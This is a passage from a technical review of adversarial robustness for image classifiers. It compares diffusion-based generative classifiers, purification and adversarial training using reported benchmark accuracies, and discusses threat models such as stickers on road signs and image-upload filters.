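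Diffusion models can't easily compute that probability, but their denoising error gives an approximation. The classifier adds noise ε to the image, has the model estimate the noise with each label as a hint, and chooses

the y with the smallest average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²

Here x_t is the image with the noise for time t added, ε_θ is the model's estimate, and the average covers many noise levels. If the hint "car" gives a better estimate than "frog", the answer is "car".

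Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested generative classifiers on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 99% for the diffusion model Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion, 92% to 99% for individual people, and 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A generative classifier should therefore have little trouble with a car repainted as brushed metal.

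Jaini and colleagues suggest that denoising biases the models towards low frequencies, and so towards overall shape. A ResNet-50 trained with the same kind of noise followed shape 57% of the time, which supports this. But Parti, which generates a picture piece by piece without any denoising, followed shape 92% of the time, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The generative classifiers were much worse than people at recognising rotated images. These tests also used fixed distortions, not ones chosen by an attacker.

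### Generative classifiers under attack

Early generative classifiers performed badly under adversarial attack. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that under L-infinity attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, two of them had 0% accuracy and a third, JEM, had 8.2%.

The robust diffusion classifier first makes five small adjustments to the image, within 8/255, to make it more probable under the diffusion model. It then classifies the adjusted image using the model's denoising errors. Its developers tested it on 512 images with attacks that took the defence into account.

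| Defence | Unmodified | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity training with generated data | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Perceptual training | 75.6% | 47.1% | 64.1% | 39.7% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 12.9% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

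The DiffPure row weakens some of the earlier evidence for purification. Nie and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy against L-infinity attacks and 55.0% against StAdv. Chen and colleagues used exact gradients and larger steps, and measured much lower accuracy. They also observed that the purified images still showed the right class. The attack worked because part of the perturbation survived purification and fooled the classifier.

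The robust diffusion classifier looks strong against all three attacks, but the StAdv result is less certain. The simple diffusion classifier has exactly the same accuracy with and without StAdv, although L-infinity noise fools it on most images. Either it is almost immune to moved pixels, or the attack was poor at finding its mistakes. The attacks used approximate gradients. Replacing these with exact ones changed accuracy by less than half a point, but that comparison was made for L-infinity attacks, with one adjustment step instead of five because exact gradients need so much memory.

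They also report that an ideal diffusion classifier, with perfect knowledge of both the training and test images, would have 100% accuracy under norm-bounded attack. This result is almost guaranteed, because an attacked image lies much closer to its own original than to any other image. It does not show how the classifier would handle large changes, such as a new colour.

Generative classifiers don't require the defender to know the attack during training, but they do need a lot of computation and a model that gives sensible probabilities to unusual images. A standard diffusion model has to run separately for every label, and ImageNet has a thousand labels. Chen and colleagues built a version that handles all labels in one pass, but tested it mainly on small images. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) fine-tunes a Stable Diffusion classifier on correct labels and reports record accuracy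 under strong attacks on CIFAR-10, which also consists of small images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much recent progress has been against perturbations with a limited norm. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) combined adversarial training with a loss term that pulls the classifier's features towards those of a diffusion model. On ImageNet, the best network was 76.3% accurate on unmodified photographs and 56.4% accurate under L-infinity attacks at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 95.1% and 72.0%, with a limit of 8/255. These results are strong for attacks with full access to the network, but the perturbations are still limited by their L-infinity or L2 norm.

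*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes a method that requires less computation, attaching a small classifier to a diffusion model's features without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues found that this approach depends heavily on randomness, and that its accuracy drops substantially when the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation at test time because adaptive attacks often break them. That rule would exclude the robust diffusion classifier.

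Purification may generalise better than adversarial training, according to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025). In its comparison, purifiers did better than even perceptual adversarial training when the type of attack changed, while adversarial training did better against new attacks of the same type. DiffPure's 12.9% against StAdv shows how much such a ranking can depend on the strength of the attack. Purification does seem to reduce accuracy less on ordinary photographs. Amerehi and Healy found that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.8% to 70.9%, compared with 63.9% for an adversarially trained version.

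*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) tries to remove semantic bias by retraining networks on attacks that target the concepts the networks use. It measures robustness with PGD, so it does not establish whether the method would resist a semantic attack.

For vision-language models, there is less evidence about attackers who adapt. Fu and Zhang warn that adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and that its protection may not carry over to other attacks. *VALD* (2026) describes a detector for attacked images and tests it on three published attacks in their standard set-ups. One of them crops the image during its search, which helps it survive common defences, but none was designed around the detector. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests models on misleading words placed in images and on natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers. These fixed collections can reveal a weakness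 but can't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps trying.

### The next attack, and a road sign

An attacker can always look for a change that the defender did not include in training, even if the defender keeps adding more. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on four kinds of attack at once. Its accuracy was 21.4% against the worst of the four and 1.1% against LPA, which it had not been trained on. Researchers also keep developing new attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes one that changes several attributes at once inside a diffusion model, and another that produces images resembling natural mistakes.

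This objection is not decisive, since perceptual training kept 27.8% accuracy against the same four attacks without training on any of them. More generally, a defence only has to cover the changes an attacker can make in a given use. Under Dai and colleagues' definitions, if everything in T is also in S, the worst-case loss over T can't be higher than over S, whatever other attacks exist.

Someone with stickers and paint can change the surface of a road sign, but can't set each pixel in the picture from a car's camera, and the change has to work as the car approaches. This rules out a frog blended across the whole scene or a uniform shift in hue. These limits matter for BlurNet. It fails as a general defence, because ordinary PGD noise always beats it, but its best version did fairly well in a small test against adaptive sticker attacks.

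The same example shows that a broader defence can cover the wrong changes. Perceptual training is meant for changes that people don't notice. A sticker is plainly visible, and Laidlaw and colleagues place visible patches outside the method's scope. AdvMix might train a sign reader to ignore colour, which could be dangerous because in much of Europe a red ring marks a prohibition and a blue disc marks an instruction.

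Restricting T also doesn't give a complete list of possible changes. The person with the stickers could write misleading words on the sign or shine a pattern onto it, and someone who broke into the car's software could change any pixel. The defender therefore has to start from what each kind of access allows, because a list of published attacks will be incomplete.

The defence also has to be worth its cost on the signs nobody has touched. On ImageNet-100, perceptual training lost 16.5 points on unmodified images and gained 32.5 against the worst of five attacks. If every error did equal harm, this would pay off only when more than a third of images were under attack:

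16.5 / (16.5 + 32.5) ≈ 34%

If an error caused by an attacker did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about one image in 200. The same calculation applies to a sign reader, with different numbers.

The reply is much weaker for a filter that checks uploaded images. The attacker supplies the file, can use any of the attacks described so far, and can often try again after a rejection. The only firm limit is that viewers must still recognise the picture, which again allows almost all semantic and blended changes.
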